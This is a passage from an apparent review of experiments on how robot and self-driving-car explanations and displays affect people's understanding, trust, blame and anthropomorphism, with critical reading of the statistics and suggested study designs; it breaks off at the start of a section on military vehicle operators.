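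The laser beams had no significant effect on the rankings, but people felt they understood the robot about equally well with either display. On a seven-point scale for how well they could perceive, understand and predict what it was doing, they averaged 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with the outlines, 5.5 with the beams and 5.6 with both. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would think the two displays were equally informative. However, the beams show what the robot can detect, and the ranking task didn't test whether people knew that. Neither display significantly changed people's ratings of their trust.

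Even a better objective score shows only that people could read and remember the outlines, not that the outlines were faithful to the network, because the researchers took the "correct" ranking from the same calculation that set the outlines' thickness. That calculation used only the robot's speed, not its steering, so an object that the robot steered around without slowing down might get a thin outline. Researchers could check whether the outlines were faithful by removing objects and rerunning the robot.

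NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that draws a robot's destination, its planned route and a safety zone over the phone's view of the room. In a test with 58 people, participants averaged 86.5% on questions about what the robot would do and where it would be safe to stand, and more than 96% said the app improved their understanding. NYU Tandon gives no score for people without the app, so the figures don't show how much it helped.

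### Whether the robot seems more or less human

Wortham and colleagues expected that people who saw R5's decisions would be less inclined to describe it in human terms. Instead, 15 of the 23 people who saw the video with the display said the robot was thinking, compared with eight of the 22 who saw it without. The researchers suggest that people think moving around a room is easy, and that the participants were surprised by how many steps the robot needed. The two groups gave it almost the same rating for intelligence.

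This result's p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold, so a single changed answer that narrowed the gap between the groups would have made it non-significant. At the science centre the difference was in the same direction but much smaller (p = 0.50). In the two experiments combined, 30 of the 50 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 21 of the 50 who did not see it. If the display had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

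In 2019 Alexandros Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues asked the question again in an experiment with 45 people. This time a phone app drew R5's plan next to the robot. The app made no significant difference to how many people said R5 was thinking (p = 0.88). But on five-point scales from the Godspeed questionnaire, those who used it rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39) and more lively (4.14 against 3.30). They also found it friendlier, and more of them said they would trust a robot like it in their home. The experiment did not test whether this greater trust was better calibrated.

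Theodorou, who also worked on these experiments, reports the opposite pattern in his 2019 thesis. In three studies, people who saw real-time information about a robot's decisions considered the robot less anthropomorphic and adjusted their expectations and trust. He argues that ABOD3 removed the "scary" mystery of why the robot behaved as it did. The thesis presents the phone app as well as ABOD3, so the 2019 experiment may be one of the three. If so, that experiment's published results are weak support for his conclusion, since the robot seemed more alive to people who used the app, and none of the questionnaire's anthropomorphism items changed significantly.

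Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the questions. People can say that a robot is thinking without believing that it has a mind, just as they say that a chess computer is thinking while it chooses a move. A viewer who watches R5's drives light up and fade can see that the robot is selecting between goals. If that is what she means by "thinking", her answer is correct and shows that she has learned something from the display. The anthropomorphism items cover other impressions, such as whether the robot seems humanlike, conscious or natural. The same display could therefore make people more likely to say that a robot thinks and less likely to see it as humanlike.

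In the Godspeed questionnaire, "alive" belongs to a separate group of items on animacy, and an insect can seem very much alive without seeming human. The higher ratings could also be due to chance. Three of the questionnaire's 24 items differed significantly, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. To settle the matter, researchers could show the same robot to more people, ask all these questions, and then ask those who said it was thinking what they meant.

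Hindemith's two experiments examined whether people who understand a robot better see it as less human. In the 2020 experiment, viewers who could explain all three failures rated the robot about 0.8 points lower on the anthropomorphism scale than viewers who could explain none. In the 2021 experiment, people who gave the robot lower anthropomorphism ratings were more likely to complete the teaching task. The evidence for this second result is weaker because the paper gives its p-value as 0.052 in one place and 0.016 in another.

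Hindemith and colleagues think that seeing a robot as human-like causes people to fail at teaching it. A human pupil is flexible enough to understand "It is a cup" as easily as "This is a cup", so someone who teaches the robot the same way will make mistakes. Some participants did chat with the robot as if it would always answer. But people rated the robot after the task, and the researchers acknowledge that failure could have made it seem more human. A robot that ignores a command may seem stubborn to someone who doesn't know which command it was waiting for. The people who saw the robot as more human-like in 2021 also reported more affinity for technology, which doesn't fit the idea that only technically naive people make this mistake.

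These two results concern differences between people who understood the robot well and people who didn't, so they don't show that giving someone a display or an explanation will make the robot seem less human to them. The R5 experiments test this better because the researchers controlled who saw the display, but their results are inconsistent.

### Who gets the blame

An explanation may also change whom people blame when a robot does something wrong. Wortham and colleagues cite Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006) as evidence that transparency makes people give robots less credit and blame, and humans more. Wortham and colleagues welcome this because it emphasises what humans do when they work with robots.

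Kim and Hinds varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other people involved. When it explained its behaviour, they blamed the other people less, but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

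For example, suppose a hospital's delivery robot stops in a corridor with a patient's medicine. A nurse who doesn't know why may suspect that a colleague sent it to the wrong ward. If the robot's screen reads "Waiting for lift", she has no reason to blame her colleague, but she may be just as annoyed with the robot. If the screen says that a colleague entered the wrong ward number, she does have reason to blame the colleague. Whom people blame may therefore depend on what the explanation says as well as on whether they get one. A late delivery is a minor harm, though, and people may judge a machine differently when it explains why it has killed someone.

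## A virtual-reality experiment with a self-driving car that explains whom it hit

*Perceptions of Moral Dilemmas in a Virtual Reality Car Simulation* (Wilson, Bryson and Theodorou, 2018) describes an experiment that put participants in the passenger seat of a simulated car. At a zebra crossing, the car had to hit one of two pedestrians, and it chose by their occupation, body size and gender, which it used as signs of their value to society. The researchers took this idea from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. They wanted to see how passengers would react when a car imposed other people's preferences on them.

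Wilson and Theodorou, who presented the work again in 2019, describe three groups. The first group believed that a human was driving. The second knew that the car drove itself but got no explanation of its choices. The third also knew this, and after a crash they got an explanation that began "The self-driving car made the decision on the basis that" and named the characteristics behind the decision. No human drove in any group, so the first two groups differed only in what they believed about the driver.

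### The ratings

Theodorou's lecture slides, *Responsible AI with Black, White, and Glass Boxes*, contain the fullest published figures. At most 17 people rated the supposed human driver, 16 the opaque car and 18 the car that explained itself. The slides list ten repetitions of the ride. Participants rated the driver or car on word pairs from the Godspeed questionnaire and on added items such as blame. Ratings run from low, where the first word of a pair fits better, to high, where the second does.

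| Item | Human driver | Opaque car | Explaining car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinelike – humanlike | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Unconscious – conscious | – | 2.75 | 1.33 |
| Intentional – unintentional | 3.09 | 2.69 | 1.83 |
| Unpredictable – predictable | 3.06 | – | 4.0 |
| Deterministic – undeterministic | 2.89 | – | 2.0 |
| Blame | 2.07 | – | 3.0 |

The dashes are averages missing from the slides, which list only statistically significant comparisons.

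People saw the opaque car as less human-like than the supposed human driver (p = 0.001). Surprisingly, the human driver averaged only 3.2 on a five-point scale. Some participants may not have believed that anyone was driving, or they may have rated the way the car moved.

The explanation further lowered ratings of the car's human-likeness, from 2.1 to 1.5 (p = 0.04). The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about zero to 1.3 points. The result for consciousness is much stronger. The average rating fell from 2.75 to 1.33, so if each person gave one rating, at least 12 of the 18 people who got explanations chose the lowest possible rating.

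As with R5's phone app, asking many questions also makes chance findings more likely. If the researchers compared the two cars on all 24 Godspeed word pairs and the five or more items they added, one or two differences would probably be significant by chance alone. The consciousness result (p = 0.001) remains significant after correcting for that many comparisons, but the results for human-likeness and intention do not.

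The result for intention has another problem. Wilson and colleagues report that the explanation made the crash seem less intentional. But the slides label the scale "Intentional – Unintentional", and on the other word pairs a low number means that the first word fits. Read that way, the fall from 2.69 to 1.83 means the crash seemed more intentional. The label is probably reversed, because otherwise people would have thought the human driver acted least intentionally of all. Still, people could reasonably see more intention in a crash after learning that the car had picked its victim by occupation.

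### Culpability and blame

Wilson and colleagues report that people found the self-driving car less morally culpable than the human driver. The slides support this for the opaque car, which averaged 2.56 against 3.37 for the human (p = 0.04).

It is unclear how the explanation affected culpability. The slides' text describes the explaining car as significantly less culpable than the opaque one, but its average culpability in the tables is 3.05, higher than the opaque car's. The tables also give two averages for the same human driver, 3.37 in one and 2.07 in the other. In the second table, the averages are too close together to produce the test result printed beside them, so at least one number must be wrong.

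The figures for blame are more consistent with the text. According to Theodorou, people blamed the human driver least, the opaque car more and the explaining car most, but the slides list only one significant difference, between the human and the explaining car. Theodorou's thesis similarly concludes that people find it harder to forgive machine-like systems than humans.

People can consider a machine less culpable and still blame it more if they use the two words differently. Someone might think that a car can't be guilty of anything, because it has no conscience, and still blame it for a death as she would blame faulty brakes. These tables don't show whether participants drew this distinction or the researchers made a scoring mistake.

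Wilson and colleagues found the lower culpability disturbing, but thought it might help people hold the right party accountable. For that to happen, people would have to shift the blame from the car to whoever chose its rule. Neither the abstract nor the slides report how much participants blamed the manufacturer or the programmers, so it's unclear whether they did.

### What the explanation could and could not change

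The 2018 abstract reports that the explanation significantly improved people's understanding of the car's decision, but it doesn't describe the test, and neither the abstract nor the slides give a score. If the researchers asked why the car had hit a particular pedestrian, people who had just read the reason would have an advantage. The robot experiments had the same problem, because the labels on a display nearly gave away the answers.

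The explanation came after the crash, too late to help anyone predict or prevent it. But after reading several explanations, a passenger might have worked out that the car spared doctors, for example, and predicted what it would do when a doctor next stepped onto the crossing. The researchers could have tested this by pausing the later rides just before the crash and asking passengers whom the car would hit.

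People rated the explaining car as more predictable than the human driver, but this doesn't show that the explanation caused the higher rating, because the two groups differed in who they thought was driving as well as in whether they got a reason. The relevant comparison is between the explaining car and the opaque car, and the slides don't list predictability among the significant differences there.

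A more serious problem is that people learned from the explanation both that the car could give a reason and that the reason was the victim's job, body or gender. Either could have made the car seem less human. Perhaps people no longer needed to imagine a mind behind the crash once they knew the rule, as the theory of effectance motivation suggests. Or perhaps they thought that only a machine would compare two people's jobs to decide which of them to hit. According to Theodorou's thesis, they saw the explaining car as more mechanical and more utilitarian, meaning that it weighed up lives to get the best total result. The impression that it was more utilitarian clearly came from the content of the rule.

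The explanation's wording may also have had an effect. It was in the third person and began by calling the car a self-driving car, a phrase participants may have read many times, while those in the opaque group had mainly the briefing to remind them that the car was a machine. A first-person explanation in a warm voice might have had a different effect.

The researchers could separate these effects by changing the rule as well as the explanation. Some participants could ride in a car that chose whom to hit by occupation and others in a car that chose at random, with half of each group given a true explanation. If both explanations made the car seem less conscious, learning the reason would be enough to cause the effect. If only the explanation about occupation did, the cause would be the offensive rule. Another group could ride with a supposed human driver who said she had chosen by occupation.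 People would probably blame her far more than the silent driver in the original experiment, and the finding that people blame machines more than humans might disappear.

The robot experiments by members of the same group avoided this problem, because a robot that looks for humans or backs away from a wall doesn't offend people. Their results for human-likeness were also much less consistent, which is a reason to suspect that some of the effect in the car experiment came from what the car did rather than from people being able to see how it decided.

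### Why passengers objected when survey respondents did not

Participants were distressed that the car ranked people by social value. In the questionnaire and in conversation afterwards, most said they would rather it chose at random. The abstract doesn't report how many people said this or which groups they belonged to.

Wilson and colleagues present this reaction as contrary to earlier findings, chiefly those of the Moral Machine survey. According to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019), that survey's more than 40 million judgements showed that people generally preferred a self-driving car to endanger fewer lives, animals instead of people, and older people instead of younger ones. They also took account of status, preferring the car to hit a criminal rather than an ordinary adult, and slightly preferring it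 to hit an ordinary adult rather than an executive or an athlete (Davnall, 2019, *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*).

Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to virtual reality. They think people answer a survey rationally but react emotionally when sitting in a car that is about to kill a pedestrian. They report that a follow-up survey supported this distinction.

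Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that virtual reality is the whole explanation, because they show that people can rank lives while wearing a headset. Kallioinen and colleagues showed 184 people virtual-reality scenes in which a car veered towards one of two groups, for instance a group with children or a larger group of adults only. The participants saw both actions and chose the more acceptable one. Their judgements broadly agreed with earlier research. Kallioinen and colleagues also describe other researchers' virtual driving experiments, in which participants steered the car themselves and tended to spare younger people over older ones.

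These experiments are an imperfect comparison. Kallioinen and colleagues stopped each scene just before the impact to avoid distressing people, and their participants chose between groups by age, number and position, not by occupation. Someone who thinks it right to spare a child may still be appalled if a car spares a person for being a lawyer.

The form of the question probably matters at least as much as the headset. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues point out in *How does the method change what we measure?* that studies of these dilemmas often use forced choices. In the Moral Machine, people see two outcomes and must choose one, even if they think occupation should not count, and they have no way to say so.

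This can make a small minority look like public opinion. Suppose 100 people have to choose whether to spare an executive or a cleaner. Ninety think jobs are irrelevant and split evenly, while the other ten always spare the executive. The executive wins by 55 votes to 45, so the survey shows a preference that nine out of ten respondents don't have. If a carmaker then programmed its cars to spare executives every time, those ninety people could rightly object that the survey never asked them whether jobs should matter.

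Unlike survey respondents, participants in the car experiment were also riding in the car that applied the rule, though they had not chosen the rule and could not change it. Theodorou suggests that passengers may not want to be associated with a car that uses such characteristics.

People's preferences in these dilemmas also change for other reasons. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a study by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and others in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the passengers. In experiments by Kallioinen and colleagues, people were more willing to endanger those in the car when they took a pedestrian's view. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) warn that anyone who bases a machine's morality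 on human choices has to account for such biases.

Wilson and colleagues therefore advise companies not to take crowd-sourced preferences at face value. That advice is sound, even if they are wrong about virtual reality. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) goes further and argues against finding out what the public prefers and programming cars accordingly. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by personal features such as age or gender in unavoidable accidents. The participants in the experiment seem to have agreed with the commission on occupation, body size and gender.

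A random choice would at least treat the two pedestrians equally. In a 2019 lecture, the philosopher John Harris called tossing a coin a way of selecting without deciding. Participants may have liked random choice for that reason, since nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. But a car that chose at random could explain very little to a victim's family.

### Whether the dilemma could happen

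The experiment is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Davnall argues that self-driving cars will not face such choices, because braking hard in a straight line is always the least risky response when a crash is unavoidable and no other vehicle is involved.

Her main argument is about tyres. Braking and steering both depend on the grip between the tyres and the road, and there is only so much of it. In the usual approximation:

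√(braking² + steering²) ≤ maximum grip

A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer has at most 80% left for braking. If it brakes harder than that, it skids, and a skidding tyre grips less than a rolling one.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and could slow by 8 metres per second every second if it used all its grip for braking. If it starts braking in a straight line ten metres from a pedestrian, it hits him at about 21 km/h. If it instead uses 60% of its grip to swerve, it moves about two metres to the side and hits whoever is standing there at about 29 km/h. The difference matters because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed. In research cited by Davnall, the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h.

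A swerving car may also spin and hit someone with its side, or pedestrians may jump into its new path. These risks would be justified only if the car could determine that the person to one side was much less valuable than the person ahead, and Davnall argues that it could not. A camera can't detect someone's occupation or criminal record, and clothing is an unreliable sign of occupation. The car would have to constantly collect personal data about everyone it might hit. This would be a huge invasion of privacy, and wealthy pedestrians could probably fake their data.

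Davnall's argument is convincing for the crash in the experiment. A real car approaching that crossing should brake, and it would have no reliable way to find out what the two pedestrians did for a living. The argument is weaker when a lorry is coming towards the car, because braking does little to reduce the force of the collision. Davnall accepts that it may then be safer to steer onto the pavement and brake there. She also concedes that better sensors could measure some of what makes swerving risky, such as kerb height.

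Defenders of these dilemmas usually argue that they can be useful even if nobody expects them on the road. Kallioinen and colleagues describe them as a way to find out which values conflict. They also repeat an argument by Bonnefon and others that the conflicts appear in statistics even if they never appear in an individual crash. For example, self-driving cars might reduce total deaths while increasing the share who are pedestrians. Engineers can cause such a shift without programming a car to choose a victim, by deciding how much room it leaves for cyclists or how fast it drives past parked cars.

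This is a good defence of asking whether pedestrians should bear more of the risk than passengers. It is a much weaker defence of a rule based on occupation, because no plausible setting for speed or distance would favour executives. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines (2022)* objects more generally that researchers misuse philosophical thought experiments when they use them to validate decision-making algorithms. Wilson and colleagues instead used the dilemma to study passengers, so not all of their results depend on its being realistic.

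The passengers' distress is the result least affected by Davnall's objection, because people can reject a rule even if no real car will ever follow it. Their rejection is a reason for carmakers not to adopt such a rule, but it doesn't show that real cars' explanations would distress people. Their preference for a random choice is also less informative than it seems, because they apparently compared it with ranking people by social value. They might have preferred a car that braked as hard as it could to either of these.

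The drop in perceived consciousness also holds for this simulation, because both groups knew that the car drove itself and only one got the explanations. It is unclear whether an ordinary explanation would have the same effect. The car in the experiment followed a rule that fits into one sentence. A real car that hit someone at dusk might report that it had detected the person 0.4 seconds too late to stop, which may not affect how conscious the car seems.

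The findings on blame are the hardest to apply to real crashes. In the experiment, the explanation revealed that the car had deliberately chosen its victim. After a real crash, the explanation would more often be that the car detected something late, misread an object or hit a pedestrian who had stepped out from behind a van. Some of these reasons would lead people to blame the manufacturer, and others might clear the car entirely.

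## Driving-simulator and video experiments with passengers

Passengers are more likely to hear a car explain why it braked or changed lanes than why it hit one person rather than another. Researchers have tested these everyday explanations in simulators, in online videos and in a real vehicle moving slowly. The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: how well participants understand the car when tested, how well they feel they understand it, how much they trust it (including ratings of confidence, comfort and safety), and how they behave, such as whether they take the wheel.

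### Saying what the car does and saying why

In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues published an experiment in which 64 people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. *Information vs situation* (2025), a later study from Uppsala University, summarises the results. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers liked this message best. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

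A driver can already feel the car braking, so she learns little from "The car is braking", whereas "Obstacle ahead" tells her where to look. The second message may therefore have improved driving by directing attention to the road, without teaching drivers how the car makes decisions. The result also comes from drivers who still had to steer. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel can't use an explanation to drive better, so it has to help her in some other way, for instance by letting her predict what the car will do.

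Koo's messages came before the car acted. In 2019 Na Du and colleagues tested whether this timing matters. In a simulator, 32 people each experienced a car that gave no explanation, one that explained before acting, one that explained afterwards, and one that explained and then let them approve or reject the action. They trusted the car more and preferred it when it explained before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

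However, an explanation given before the car acts is also a warning. A passenger who hears "Stopping for a cyclist" learns that the car is about to stop as well as why. Du and colleagues had no group that heard only a warning, such as "Stopping", so the benefit may have come from the warning alone.

### How much detail passengers want

The Uppsala researchers showed 206 licensed drivers a series of still images with a narrated story that put them at the wheel of an automated car. In one story, another car cut in on a busy motorway. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view behind some trees. Half saw a simple display with a map and the car's speed, and the others saw a detailed one that listed all the data the car was processing and the action it recommended.

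People with the detailed display trusted the car more during the unexpected moment of each story. The two groups differed most in how comfortable they felt when the car slowed down before the school. A randomly chosen person with the detailed display would be more comfortable than one with the simple display about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a small to moderate effect, and the type of road mattered much more than the display. On the suburban street, trust also recovered among people with the simple display as soon as they saw the school.

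After each scene, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking over the driving. On the motorway, the detailed display raised trust but made no significant difference to these choices. In the suburban street, it made people more willing to leave the car in control, but only when the reason for slowing was hidden.

Detail can also expose a car's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers would rather not know about such mistakes. They gave 39 people three rides of about four to five minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, with spoken explanations. On one ride the explanations used vague terms, calling a traffic light a "traffic sign", a pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two rides the explanations used specific terms. One of these rides had a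 single mistake in 22 explanations, such as calling a car a van, and the other had 12 mistakes in 24, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations that hid the mistakes as with precise ones that contained one mistake (averages of 4.89 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale), although Omeiza and colleagues had expected them to feel safer with the vague ones. Anxiety also barely differed. Some people complained that the vague explanations were hard to understand, and seven complained about their timing, compared with one on each of the other rides. One passenger wanted to hear the explanation a few metres before the car stopped, which fits the results on timing.

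A carmaker with a reasonably accurate system therefore seems to gain little by hiding its occasional mistakes. The experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none, because every ride included spoken explanations. Each kind also had a different route through the simulated town, which may have affected the ratings.

In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested displays in a real vehicle, a driverless pod that carried 25 employees of a car manufacturer around an indoor arena with cardboard pedestrians. Each person took four rides. On one, a screen showed only basic information such as the destination and arrival time. On the other three, passengers also saw which hazards the pod had supposedly detected and where it was about to go, shown in an animation, on a camera image or on the windscreen. Passengers preferred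 the windscreen and the animation, and they trusted the pod significantly more with these displays than they had before the trial.

Part of this rise may have come from riding in the pod without an accident. More importantly, the pod followed a programmed path and the researchers played prerecorded animations that matched its position, so the displays did not show what the pod had detected. This is a common way to test a design before the technology exists, but it shows that people can come to trust a vehicle more while watching a display that has no connection to its decisions.

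### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States, mostly young adults, simulated videos of a car driving correctly through situations such as roadworks or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each video lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the explanation appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it aloud. Participants saw every situation three times, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." One inaccurate version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and another also gave the wrong action, merging right.

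| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were highly significant. When the car misstated its own action, confidence fell by a further half point if that action would have caused an accident. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in situations people rated as difficult to drive in, and less in those they rated as dangerous.

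Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving, which was identical in all three versions. But the reaction is reasonable, because if a car reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, either the driving system has misidentified her or a separate program has described her wrongly. The passenger can't tell which, and a misidentification by the driving system would be dangerous in other situations.

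The effect may be smaller in real cars. Participants watched the same drive three times with only the explanation changed, which drew attention to the mistakes and probably let some people guess the purpose of the experiment. A passenger in a real car hears one explanation and may be looking at her phone. The experiment also had no version without explanations, so the results don't show whether accurate explanations made people more comfortable than none.

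In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, people took longer rides and saw each event only once, but mistakes had a similar effect. When half the explanations were wrong instead of one in 22, perceived safety fell from 4.93 to 3.86 and anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and they pressed it an average of 4.9 times instead of 1.6. But their wish to take over rose from 3.31 to 3.87, which was not statistically significant.

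These reactions would protect passengers only from mistakes they can see. A passenger looking out of the window can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but Ana would have no reason to doubt a car that said it was slowing for the children. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on another kind of system, which found that non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations. A false explanation that fits the scene could therefore raise trust.

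Neither experiment tested calibrated trust, because the car drove well throughout.

### Whether passengers understand the car

Of these five experiments since 2020, only one tested whether people understood the car, and it was part of a doctoral thesis. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, showed 101 people in Britain 24 driving situations as sequences of images, with captions that the car had supposedly written. He divided the participants at random into four groups, each with a different type of caption:

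- "What" captions described what the car was doing.
- "Why" captions gave the reason for it.
- "Why not" captions explained why the car had not done something else.
- "What if" captions described what would happen if the car did something.

Everyone then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions about situations without captions. Ten were about who had broken a traffic rule, ten about what the car would do next, and ten about which statement best described the situation. To stop people from relying on what they already knew, Omeiza made the cars drive on the right and invented some of the road signs.

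| Caption | Quiz score (0–30) | Rating of the explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People who had read "why not" captions answered about four more questions correctly than those who had read "what" captions, and did best on the questions about what the car would do next. This is better evidence of understanding than most of the robot experiments offer, because participants had to apply what they had learned after the explanations were gone.

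The reason these captions worked is less clear. In many situations, writers following the template for "why not" captions had to state the relevant traffic rule emphatically. For example, when a car pulled out of a side road, the caption added that cars on side roads must give way to those on the main road. The quiz depended heavily on such rules, so people may have learned more because the captions contained more of them, rather than because they contrasted the car's action with an alternative. Omeiza could have checked this by giving every group the same rules. He also had no group without captions, so the quiz shows which type helped more but not how much people would have learned from the images alone.

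People's ratings of explanations can be a poor guide to which type helps them understand the car best. Participants rated seven qualities of the explanations, including whether they helped them understand the car. People with "why" captions gave the highest ratings, significantly higher than people with "why not" captions, but came second to them on the quiz. Across all participants, ratings and quiz scores were only weakly related, and the relationship was just short of significant (p = 0.051).

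People who showed better understanding on the quiz did not gain more trust in automated cars than people who scored lower (p = 0.71), and agreement with most statements about trust fell after the experiment. This may be because some of the situations ended in near-misses and crashes. Learning that a car can't always avoid other people's mistakes may improve someone's understanding of it but make them want it less. The wording of the statements may also have contributed. Before the experiment, one item said that the participant had confidence in these cars. Afterwards it said that her confidence had increased, so someone whose confidence was high and unchanged would have had to disagree.

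It remains uncertain whether explanations raise or lower trust in dangerous situations. Two accounts of a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues contradict each other. *Information vs situation* reports that explanations that gave a cause led to the lowest trust when people thought the risk was high, whereas Omeiza writes that they led to the highest.

Researchers have also learned little about whether explanations lead passengers to take over. Koo's participants could steer and brake, but those in the recent experiments could only say what they would do or feel. Omeiza and colleagues didn't let passengers take control because they wanted everyone to have the same ride. This made the rides easier to compare, but a person who says she would rely on the car may still grab the wheel when a lorry pulls out. Researchers could test this by letting passengers intervene in a simulator and recording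 whether they take over when the car needs help and leave it alone when it doesn't.

### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments were short, and researchers wrote or edited them beforehand. A language model could instead write a new one for each situation. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that drives fast, drives comfortably or stops at a passenger's request. Language models interpret the request, determine when the passenger needs an explanation and write it. The paper's abstract reports how well the car drove but no results for passengers.

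Researchers have tried similar explanations with people who use a robotic guide dog. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 explained the robot's movements in a few words. The model had information either about obstacles alone or about both obstacles and the route. The experiment was designed to measure how good people found the explanations and how much they trusted the robot.

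Ratings are a particularly weak test here because a guide dog's user may be unable to see the obstacle, so she can't notice the kind of mistake that upset Kaufman's participants. Language models also write fluently whether or not they have the right information. A better experiment would give one group explanations based on the machine's actual decision and another group equally fluent guesses, then ask both what the machine would do in a new situation. If the groups gave the same ratings but different answers, ratings couldn't be used to detect false explanations.

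### Names, voices and trust

People's trust in a car also depends on how human it seems. In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley published an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third had the same automated car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People trusted Iris most and the ordinary car least. They also blamed Iris less than the unnamed automated car for a crash that another driver caused and neither car could avoid. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (2021), and add that people rated the mental abilities of cars with human features more highly.

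Iris gave people largely the same information that the experimenter gave those in the unnamed automated car, and both cars drove the same way, so the extra trust probably came from Iris's name, gender and voice. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because the car got all three together. In Kaufman's experiment, wrong explanations lowered trust even though the car drove just as well as before. In both experiments, people judged the driving partly by how the car communicated.

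Wang and colleagues tried to vary transparency and human-likeness in one experiment. Thirty people drove in a simulator with a small robot that had an animated face and a young woman's voice. It greeted them, and while they drove it announced a phone call and told a joke. It explained nothing about the driving. For half of them, the robot said "Ding Ding Ding" before announcing the call. This group enjoyed the exchange more but looked at the robot for longer and kept less steadily to their lane. Their trust was almost the same as the other group's (6.48 against 6.43 out of 7), and adding facial expressions to the joke made no significant difference to trust either. With 15 people in each group and ratings so close to the maximum, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

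The two influences are also hard to separate. Wang and colleagues counted the "Ding Ding Ding" both as information about what the robot had perceived and as a human touch, because people make such noises themselves. If it had raised trust, nobody could have told which was responsible.

A spoken explanation has the same problem, because learning the reason may make a car seem less human while the voice makes it seem more so. An experiment that adds both at once measures only their combined effect. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on talking assistants in cars, notes that speech can increase both trust and the impression that a car is human-like. The explanations in the 2025 virtual-reality experiment also referred to "my lane", as a human driver would.

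To separate them, researchers need at least four groups. Two groups would get true reasons for the car's actions, one as text and one in a human voice. The other two would get messages of the same length that give no reason, such as "Arriving in four minutes", again as text or in the same voice. Suppose the groups rated the car's human-likeness from 1 to 5 as follows (these numbers are invented):

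| | No reason | True reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Human voice | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Giving a reason lowers the rating by 0.5 in each row, and using a voice raises it by 0.8 in each column. Because the voice has the larger effect, researchers who compared only a car with plain text messages (2.4) and a talking car that explained itself (2.7) would wrongly conclude that explanations make cars seem more human.

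The text and voice versions should use the same wording, preferably without "I" or "my". Afterwards everyone should take a quiz about new situations, rate how well they understand the car and how much they trust it, and ride in it with a working brake pedal. Two more groups could receive a plausible but false reason, one as text and one in the human voice. If the voice made people more willing to believe the false reason, giving cars a friendly voice would also make their false explanations harder to notice.

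## Experiments with operators of uncrewed military vehicles

The operator of several uncrewed military vehicles gets recommendations from a planning program, which researchers call an agent, and must accept or reject each one, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car usually hears an explanation of something the car has already decided to do. Researchers can therefore make some recommendations wrong and count how often people accept the wrong ones, which is more informative than asking people to rate their trust.

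### Three levels of information

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out. It borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided awareness of a changing situation into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The model divides what an agent should show its operator in the same way:

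1. Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
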